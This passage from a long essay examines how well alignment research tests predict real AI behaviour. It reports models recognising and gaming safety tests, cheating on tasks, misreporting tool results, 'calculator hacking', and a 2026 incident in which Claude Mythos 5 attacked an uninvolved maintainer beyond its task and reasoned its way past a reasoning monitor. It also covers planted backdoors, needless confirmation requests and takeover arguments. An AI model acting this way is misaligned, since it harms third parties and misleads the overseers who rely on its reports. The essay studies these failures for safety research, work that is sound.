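- *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic suppressed awareness in a Claude Mythos model as well, and that it too behaved worse, mainly by cooperating with misuse.
- Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.
- In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months.
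- Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

Anthropic searched the activations of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, for awareness of being tested that had shaped a real choice. It found this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated safety audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Nobody can correct the test scores for that effect without an estimate of it.

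A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, the general-access version of the same model, cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. After the researcher added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did this work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative. Still, Gray Swan's low cheating rate for Fable 5.2 may partly reflect how often the model recognised Gray Swan's tests.

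*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions that at least one outside evaluator declined to assess a particular model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Models can also behave less safely in tests than in real use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its score substantially, raising it if the explanation was right and lowering it if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed a test's purpose wrongly.

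Awareness of being tested can bias a model's score in either direction, depending on what the model thinks the testers want. A model that thinks a test is about finishing the job, for example, might ignore a warning that it would obey in ordinary work. Researchers therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting a standard amount, and they need to check low safety scores as carefully as high ones.

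Developers could try to keep models from learning what tests look like. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and monitoring methods from training data, but this has not yet been shown to work. Anthropic instead asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If training achieved this, it would no longer matter whether Claude could recognise a test. But to check this, researchers would still need to know which situations Claude takes for tests and which it takes for real, and compare its behaviour in the two.

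### Models with planted faults

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the case for model organisms in 2023. The most worrying failures, such as a model that hides its real aims, might arise naturally only in systems that are already dangerous. If researchers plant a similar fault in a weaker model, they can study how it develops and test remedies early. They also know what they planted, so they can check whether a method for finding hidden faults gets the right answer.

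How closely the organism has to resemble a naturally faulty model depends on the conclusion. In 2024 another group led by Hubinger planted deceptive behaviour in language models and found that it survived safety training. That is enough to show that safety training does not always remove such behaviour. In 2025, teams worked out what goal their colleagues had planted in a model, partly by examining its activations. To conclude that the same methods would expose a goal that arose by accident, we have to assume that models represent planted and accidental goals in similar ways.

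*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that model organisms, which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it, may not be realistic proxies for models that acquire the fault in ordinary training. Researchers usually make an organism by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, in this case on examples of the fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary texts, unrelated to the fault, through each of 33 such organisms and the model it came from. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first five words or word fragments and translated the result into words. For an organism trained on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary".

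They then gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out the subject of each organism's training. It got the general subject right for 91% of the organisms after sending each one at most five prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. A method that easily finds planted faults might therefore miss a fault that came from ordinary training.

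The traces seem to arise because every training example was about the same subject, so the model learned to represent that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues mixed in unrelated text, the traces faded, and when half the text was unrelated, the agent mostly failed. They recommended mixing in as much unrelated text as possible, although some models then learned the planted facts less well.

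In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much depends on the training recipe. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained the models on sample conversations, on invented documents that conveyed the quirk, or on pairs of answers in which the quirky one counted as better. They used each kind of data with and without unrelated text, making six recipes. In a seventh, they worked the quirk into the preference training that one model's developers had originally used, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

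This gave 61 organisms. The team adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk might be easier to find. They also trained 96 more models to imitate organisms built on the other base model, a process called distillation. One of their tools for finding the quirks was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often it led to the right answer:

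| How the model got its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Quirk worked into the usual preference training | 10.8% |
| Imitating a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a model trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The order of the recipes from easiest to hardest also changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model, so testing a tool on a single organism does not give a reliable score. Mixing in unrelated text did not reliably hide the quirk. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, made it easier in two and left it about as hard to find in four.

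If the recipe closest to ordinary training is also the most realistic, the usual organisms make this tool look about four times better than it is. But both base models were tiny by current standards, with about a billion parameters each, and none of the quirks was dangerous. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages of training to be even harder to find, but did not test this.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether an organism is a good stand-in. They reasoned that it should still resemble the model it came from in everything except the planted fault. They measured this in four ways:

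- its score on a test of general knowledge
- the quality of its answers in ordinary conversation
- whether an AI judge could tell its written reasoning from the original model's (a judge who can only guess is right half the time)
- how many of the words decoded from its activations on unrelated text were about the planted fault

Each measure is scaled so that 1 means indistinguishable from the original model. Some model organisms had drifted far from the original, with one published collection averaging 0.86 for conversation and 0.47 for written reasoning. Two of the cake-baking organisms each showed their quirk in 71% of cases, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation.

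The measures predicted how much the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely next words, revealed about a model's quirk. In 19 model organisms from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, it revealed more in those that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and conversational ability (0.61). So drift made quirks harder to find with this tool, while Minder and colleagues found that narrow training made them easier to find. Both can be true, because a damaged model may give garbled readings, while a model whose activations always carry traces of its training subject gives obvious ones.

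Wang and colleagues then planted medical biases in a larger model with 8 billion parameters, and the relationship changed with the bias. Among organisms biased by the patient's race, a related tool uncovered more in those that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among those biased by gender, it uncovered less in those that had kept better conversational ability (−0.40). Researchers can therefore use the measures to spot damaged organisms, but can't yet use them to judge whether a tool's score is too high or too low. The evidence is also only correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

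They also disagree with Minder and colleagues about the remedy. In all six of their comparisons, mixing in ordinary chat data made the organism's written reasoning less like the original's, because the model copied the style of the added text. They recommend training on preference pairs and then averaging the organism's parameters with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(organism)

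Setting q = 1 leaves the organism unchanged, and setting q = 0 removes the fault. In one organism, q = 0.8 kept the bias about as strong and brought the model closer to the original.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes another attempt at a better model organism, one that deliberately misses difficult security flaws but stays close to the original model in general ability. None of the study's organisms could fully describe the difficult flaws they were supposed to know about, partly because the original model couldn't reliably find them either. This problem limits weak organisms in general, because a model can't hide knowledge it doesn't have.

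### Which links have been tested

Researchers found these faults by testing their own proxies, which counts in the field's favour. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic checked whether the model recognised tests without saying so, and published a result that made the model look worse. Szablewski and colleagues tested Minder and colleagues' remedy within a year and found it unreliable. By contrast, doctors gave drugs for extra heartbeats to hundreds of thousands of people before the CAST trial measured the drugs' effect on deaths.

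Comparing model organisms with each other can reveal only some errors. If two organisms with the same quirk give different results, one may be unrealistic, but the comparison doesn't show which. To find out, researchers would need models with known faults that nobody planted. None of the three studies of planted faults tested its tools on such a model.

The link between planted and natural faults is the weakest that researchers have examined. Studies of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters have shown that the training recipe affects results, but mainly for tools that look for hidden traits. Much less is known about whether a remedy that removes a planted fault would remove a natural one.

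For staged tests, the evidence comes from much more capable models. Anthropic showed that awareness of being tested affected the results of some tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 but not others. This supports claims about that model and those tests, but the tests of Fable 5.2 need their own check because Fable 5.2 reacted to a hint of testing that its predecessor almost ignored.

The link between safety tests and present use is the easiest to check, because developers can observe both. Hsu and Arnesen checked it for six models and one kind of decision, and found a gap. Medical statisticians would also ask whether a change in training that improves the test score improves behaviour in use, and by how much. Answering that would require measuring both changes across a series of models, just as estimating a trial-level association requires a series of trials.

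Nobody can yet test whether these proxies will track their target in models more capable than today's. Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being evaluated, which is a reason to expect staged tests to become less reliable unless developers find a way to make that awareness harmless. For benchmarks and model organisms, there is no trend to extrapolate. If a tool finds a quirk planted in a billion-parameter model, that is evidence only about models of that kind.

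## What outcome data does alignment research receive?

Once a company releases an AI model, it can observe the model's behaviour in huge numbers of conversations within days, and it often releases the next model within months. Cancer researchers may wait more than a decade to learn whether a surrogate endpoint predicted survival. But this data from released models can correct a safety test only if somebody compares it with what the test predicted.

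### Forecasting a model's behaviour before release

A project at OpenAI comes closest to the way medical statisticians validate a surrogate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often a new model would misbehave, then checked the forecast against real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, June 2026).

The team starts with recent conversations between users and the current model. It cuts each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and the new model writes the next reply. If someone asked ChatGPT three questions about a tax form, for example, the team might keep everything up to the second question and have the new model answer it. An automated search looks through these replies for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour, and the team adds any it finds to its list. The team then finalises the instructions for the AI graders that label each kind.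 The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour. After the release, the same graders label the new model's replies in real conversations.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team filed one set of forecasts before the release, improved the simulation, and filed a new set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For the earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

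They compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard safety tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and cover nine kinds of disallowed content. In 13 cases, the rate of such content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the standard tests did so in 7.

This advantage is smaller than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind forecast. Three of the standard tests' six misses concern extremist content. Those tests had recorded no failures on such content in any model, so they gave no direction. If we include small changes, both methods gave the right direction for seven of the nine kinds of content in GPT-5.4.

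The team also compared its forecasts with the simplest alternative, assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer for 8 of 11. But a developer can't choose to trust the simulation only in those cases, because nobody knows before the release which rates will change that much.

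These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating something it had reasoned was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

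The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for the answer, was too low by a factor of 21. The old model's rate would have been a much better guide. Errors this large were rare, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

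Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecasts correlated with the actual rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the actual rates, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the actual rates at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's old rates correlate almost as strongly, at 0.87. The correlation between the changes the simulation predicted for each behaviour and the changes that followed is a closer match to medicine's trial-level association. For GPT-5.4, it is only about 0.4, or about 0.7 without calculator hacking. With 20 behaviours and one release, neither figure is precise.

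Because the outcomes were available, the team could look for the cause of the errors. They simulated GPT-5.4 again, this time using real conversations between people and GPT-5.4. The users' messages were now right, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspected the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the released product, and has since fixed it. Weather forecasters use the same technique when they rerun a bad forecast with one region of the atmosphere corrected.

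The method also largely avoids evaluation awareness, because the prompts come from real users. A detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated search would have found it before that model's release. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour the team knows of in the ChatGPT conversations it studied, and one case can show that the search can work but not how often it would miss new misbehaviour.

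Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems as they work. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff and had a second AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. When this second model could consult the original files and records of past responses, another AI model could no longer tell simulated work from real work. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without those aids.

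Outsiders can't access private conversations, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. With this data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. External reviewers could therefore do a rough version of the same check, at least for chatbots.

### Failures too rare to sample

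Simulated deployment works for behaviours that occur a few times per 100,000 replies, but alignment researchers worry most about failures that may be far rarer and far worse.

Suppose researchers check n conversations and find no case of some failure. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would give an empty sample 5% of the time:

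(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

A failure that never appears in 1.3 million conversations could still occur at a rate of about 2.3 per million, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day could then have 230 such failures daily. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion conversations, researchers would need three billion conversations without a case.

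Even these limits assume that the graders notice every failure and that future users will behave like past ones. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this in the calculation. That would detect rarer failures, but only where past conversations resemble the situations that trigger them. A new model may fail at something the old one could not attempt, and the old model's conversations would include no suitable case.

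### Learning from incidents

When a serious failure happens, researchers can study it closely. In July 2026 AISI was testing whether Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, could break into a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

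The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated person. If this was simply a mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident. In long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's record of its work into a summary. The team took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. A simulator generated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, the team asked the model whether going ahead would harm a real person.

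After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would be harmful and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the team also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So a simple mistake about the facts can't explain the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the idea that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model. The team calls its evidence about the cause indirect because it relied on what the models wrote and had no details of their training.

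Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was clear in only three models when the question was just whether the maintainer was real. The result still supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's warning that a model's answers to safety questions may not predict what it does as an agent.

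To find out how common the problem was, the team built 100 simulated hacking tests in which the model could attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
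| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might carry out the attack.

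Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much of the improvement was real, because these models suspected far more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 mentioned this suspicion in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the responses to its actions were fabricated.

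Anthropic studied four incidents of its own, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. A configuration error had given the models internet access, though their instructions stated that they had none. Anthropic first thought the models had mistaken the real targets for part of a simulation. After replaying the incidents with altered evidence and examining the models' activations, it concluded that this explanation was too generous. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning and to recklessness, meaning that the models pursued the task even when doing so could cause harm.

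Anthropic's audits before release had not detected misalignment this severe. The company had never run a hacking test that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has now added one. In Anthropic's simulated version of an incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. In AISI's simulations, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because the scenarios and definitions differ. Mythos 5's rate was well above its successors' in both sets of simulations, but developers can't use either set to determine how often a model would do this in real use.

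The incidents quickly changed how researchers test models. By the end of September, AISI had published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports a test of this kind that AISI ran before the model's release. By contrast, Hampton's team took 13 years to publish its lorcainide trial, an early warning about heart rhythm drugs.

Finding the incidents was harder than acting on them. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed it. It was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. None of the models had tried to hide what they did.

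Monitoring can also fail because of what a model writes. Anthropic checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. In December 2026 AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

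This makes the number of reported incidents hard to interpret. Suppose one model causes 100 failures and monitors catch half, so the developer learns of 50. If the next model causes 200 and monitors catch a tenth, the developer learns of 20. Reports have fallen by 60% while failures have doubled. To correct for this, a developer has to estimate what share of failures its monitors catch, for example by running them on known failures. Anthropic did this, but three incidents are too few for a good estimate.

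### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies also use outcome data when they argue that a model is safe enough. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claimed, among other things, that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly and were very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affected all their behaviour. It based the second claim partly on its experience with earlier models, which is a form of outcome data.

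METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

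METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for a later review of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

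If limited capability is the main reason for the low risk, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about whether safety training works. A badly aligned model that was too weak to cause a catastrophe would have produced the same record. Limited capability also becomes a weaker reason with each more capable model, so a developer can't conclude that the next release is low-risk without new evidence.

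### Can researchers learn from the decisive failure?

People noticed, survived and could replay all of these incidents. Some researchers think people will be able to do none of this with the failure that matters most. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people will have to align the first dangerously capable system on the first attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

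Alignment research may receive no useful feedback for two reasons. First, a system that can tell when people are watching could behave well until it no longer had to. Its record would look exactly like a safe system's, so collecting more of the same data would not help. Second, if a system caused a catastrophe or took control from the people running it, its developers would learn too late that their tests had been wrong. Either problem can occur without the other, since developers might discover a hidden failure in time to fix it, or see a failure clearly and be unable to undo it.

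Paul Christiano, who had proposed the focus on prosaic AGI, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that people can't learn from a failure that kills them, but argued that they can learn much about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. On this view, less capable systems will show similar faults earlier and more clumsily, while people can still study and correct them.

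The incidents of 2026 partly support Christiano's view. Anthropic regards them as more severe cases of behaviour it had already reported, such as Claude Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. In AISI's simulations, the rate of attempted attacks rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra, which is the kind of gradual warning Christiano would expect.

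But a gradual warning is useful only if people understand it. Anthropic had published the milder cases, and its audits still did not lead it to expect the severe ones. GPT-5.5's score of 0% would have reassured anyone who didn't read its reasoning. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its risk report that a model's capabilities and inclinations could change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would leave developers with no intermediate models to learn from.

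The incidents provide less evidence about concealment, since the models in Anthropic's four cases did not try to hide their actions. Christiano's view would gain support if researchers caught weak models making clumsy attempts at deception, and these attempts gradually became more skilful from one model to the next. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if researchers discovered that a model had been deceiving them successfully for a long time, with no clumsy attempts in earlier models. The first kind of evidence is easier to obtain, because researchers can see clumsy deception at once but can see successful deception only after it has stopped working. The cases they know about will therefore make deception look easier to catch than it is.

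Researchers can learn about irreversible failures only by extrapolating from reversible ones. How far they can trust the extrapolation depends on whether the same faults cause both. In the replays, Mythos 5 continued a harmful attack because it was focused single-mindedly on finishing its task. The July incident would be a useful warning of a catastrophe that a more capable system caused for the same reason. But if the cause were a long-term aim that the system had hidden, a test built from the incident might not detect it.

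## Does current alignment research keep the central question in view?

Alignment researchers can only experiment on existing models, so they have to choose projects they hope will still matter when systems are far more capable. Some of their colleagues think most of them choose badly. These critics think the field works on problems that are easier than the one that matters, and that solving them will not lead to a solution to the hard one.

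### How a field could drift

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth explains the drift with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge a difficult question. Alice learns why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he is producing something, but it is very hard to measure whether his work makes human survival more likely.

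This selection can reshape a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easy one. Each year, 80% of those on the hard problem leave because they have no results to show, and 10% of those on the easy problem leave for other reasons. After two years, 2 people are still working on the hard problem and about 40 on the easy one, although nobody has changed their mind about which matters more. The same thing would happen if the easy problem were the right one to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges, so counting who works on each problem can't show that the field has gone wrong.

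Wentworth thinks people also flinch away from hard problems. His third newcomer, Carol, notices that a capable system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so they would never see the problem and could not train it away. She briefly wonders whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier. She finds a reason for switching only afterwards, for example that the easier version is useful progress or that future AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth expects that if someone argued her out of one reason, she would find another. This part of his account is hard to test, because any defence a researcher offers can count as a rationalisation.

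He takes it as given that most of the field has drifted and links to arguments elsewhere, because answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. His post therefore offers an explanation of the drift but little evidence of how far it has gone.

As a remedy, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he says often see a way into the hard problems, and letting them form a community mostly separate from the current field. A commenter pointed out that if good work of this kind shows no results for years, funders have trouble deciding whom to support.

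### What Soares calls the hard part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more specific about what the field misses in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when at some point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond what it was trained on but its good behaviour will not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had more children and gave them an appetite for sex as a means to that end, but once people were clever enough, they invented birth control.

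Soares then went through other researchers' plans and asked whether each would help to keep a system on course through such a turn:

| Plan | Soares's objection |
|---|---|
| Train AI systems to be truthful, then ask them whether they are plotting anything | Nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and truth is harder to define than diamond |
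| Train a second system to report what the first one knows | After the turn, the first system's concepts may be unreadable to the second. If the second system makes the same leap, somebody has to keep it honest too |
| Divide the work among narrow AI services | The services will be too weak to matter, or one of them will be general enough to bring back the whole problem |

Soares was more favorable to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and wanted more of it. But he thought it would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked after the turn, the system happened to be easy to aim, and researchers understood the system well enough to aim it. Most of these researchers seemed to him to have much lower ambitions. He thought Wentworth's plan was one of the few that did address the hard part, but he doubted that it would work. Wentworth wanted to find a common format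 for concepts that any intelligent system would share.

He wrote these exchanges as dialogues with imaginary versions of his colleagues and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of them. He also praised work on other real problems.

Soares's objections depend heavily on the sharp left turn. One of his imagined opponents replies that each training step makes a system slightly more capable and slightly better aligned, so its capabilities would never outpace its alignment. Soares answers that many of the gains will come from outside training, just as most of what people can do today comes from culture and textbooks rather than from recent genetic changes. In AISI's simulations, attacks became more common from one OpenAI model to the next, which looks more like a gradual change than a sudden turn. This evidence cannot settle the disagreement, because a jump could still come later.

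### The case for working on easier problems

Defenders of incremental work point out that nobody planned the route to today's AI either. ChatGPT was GPT-3 with some extra training, and GPT-3 was a much larger GPT-2. GPT-2 used the transformer, a network design that kept one component of earlier designs and dropped the rest. If the hard part of alignment needs ideas far beyond what anyone can work out now, researchers have to start with whatever early steps they can find and keep checking whether they are getting closer to the hard part. Most of their work will not end up in the solution, but they can't tell in advance which parts will.

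This argument has the same weakness as other histories of unplanned discovery, which is that people remember the chains of research that succeeded. Alignment researchers also have a deadline that AI developers did not, because they need the answer before somebody builds a system that is dangerous without it.

In the discussion below *The Field of AI Alignment*, one commenter recalled that many language researchers had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress towards real understanding. That view was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. The commenter also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading AI conference contribute nothing to general AI. AI is still advancing alarmingly fast, so a field can succeed even when most of its work is useless.

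Wentworth replied that in alignment the useless work is also the most popular. He suggested asking whether a piece of work will still be relevant after researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed unpredictably. He thought interpretability might pass this test. He wrote that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

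Another commenter thought Alice gave up too soon. The known objections to eliciting latent knowledge and to debate show that these methods can fail in the worst case, but not that every combination of methods would fail. Researchers who stop at the first obstacle won't find a combination that works.

Other researchers don't expect anyone to solve alignment completely and aim to reduce the risk bit by bit. If better monitoring prevented a quarter of the equally likely failures that could lead to a catastrophe, it would reduce the risk by a quarter, even with alignment unsolved. This reasoning works if the danger comes from many separate failures. If most of it comes from a single event in which all such measures fail together, as Soares expects, better monitoring of today's models reduces the total risk very little.

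### Sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given one of the fullest accounts of alignment researchers checking their own proxy. The proxy was a score for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for reading a model's activations (the lists of numbers it uses to represent text).

A model seems to use many more concepts than there are numbers in the list. Each number therefore plays a part in many concepts, and reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary:

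x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction the autoencoder has learned, and each f is the strength of that direction in this text. Training rewards the autoencoder for copying x accurately and for keeping almost all the strengths at zero. Researchers hoped that each direction would then match a concept a person could recognise, such as "bridge" or "French".

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the autoencoder's dictionary, the team measured reconstruction error, which is the difference between a model's activation and the sum of dictionary entries used to approximate it, for a given number of entries. The team developed autoencoders with smaller errors and showed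 that the method worked on large models.

A perfect reconstruction from a few recognisable parts would have been a great success, but nobody expected one or knew how small the error had to be for the tool to be useful. Neel Nanda said in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

The team then tried to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task, detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. In a March 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared them with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. Training sets the weights from labelled examples.

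The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better than a linear probe on unfamiliar requests. A linear probe can use every number in the activation, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A detector that used only a few recognisable concepts should be less prone to this. The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples, some disguised with "jailbreaks", which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources with different jailbreaks. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

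| Detector | Result |
|---|---|
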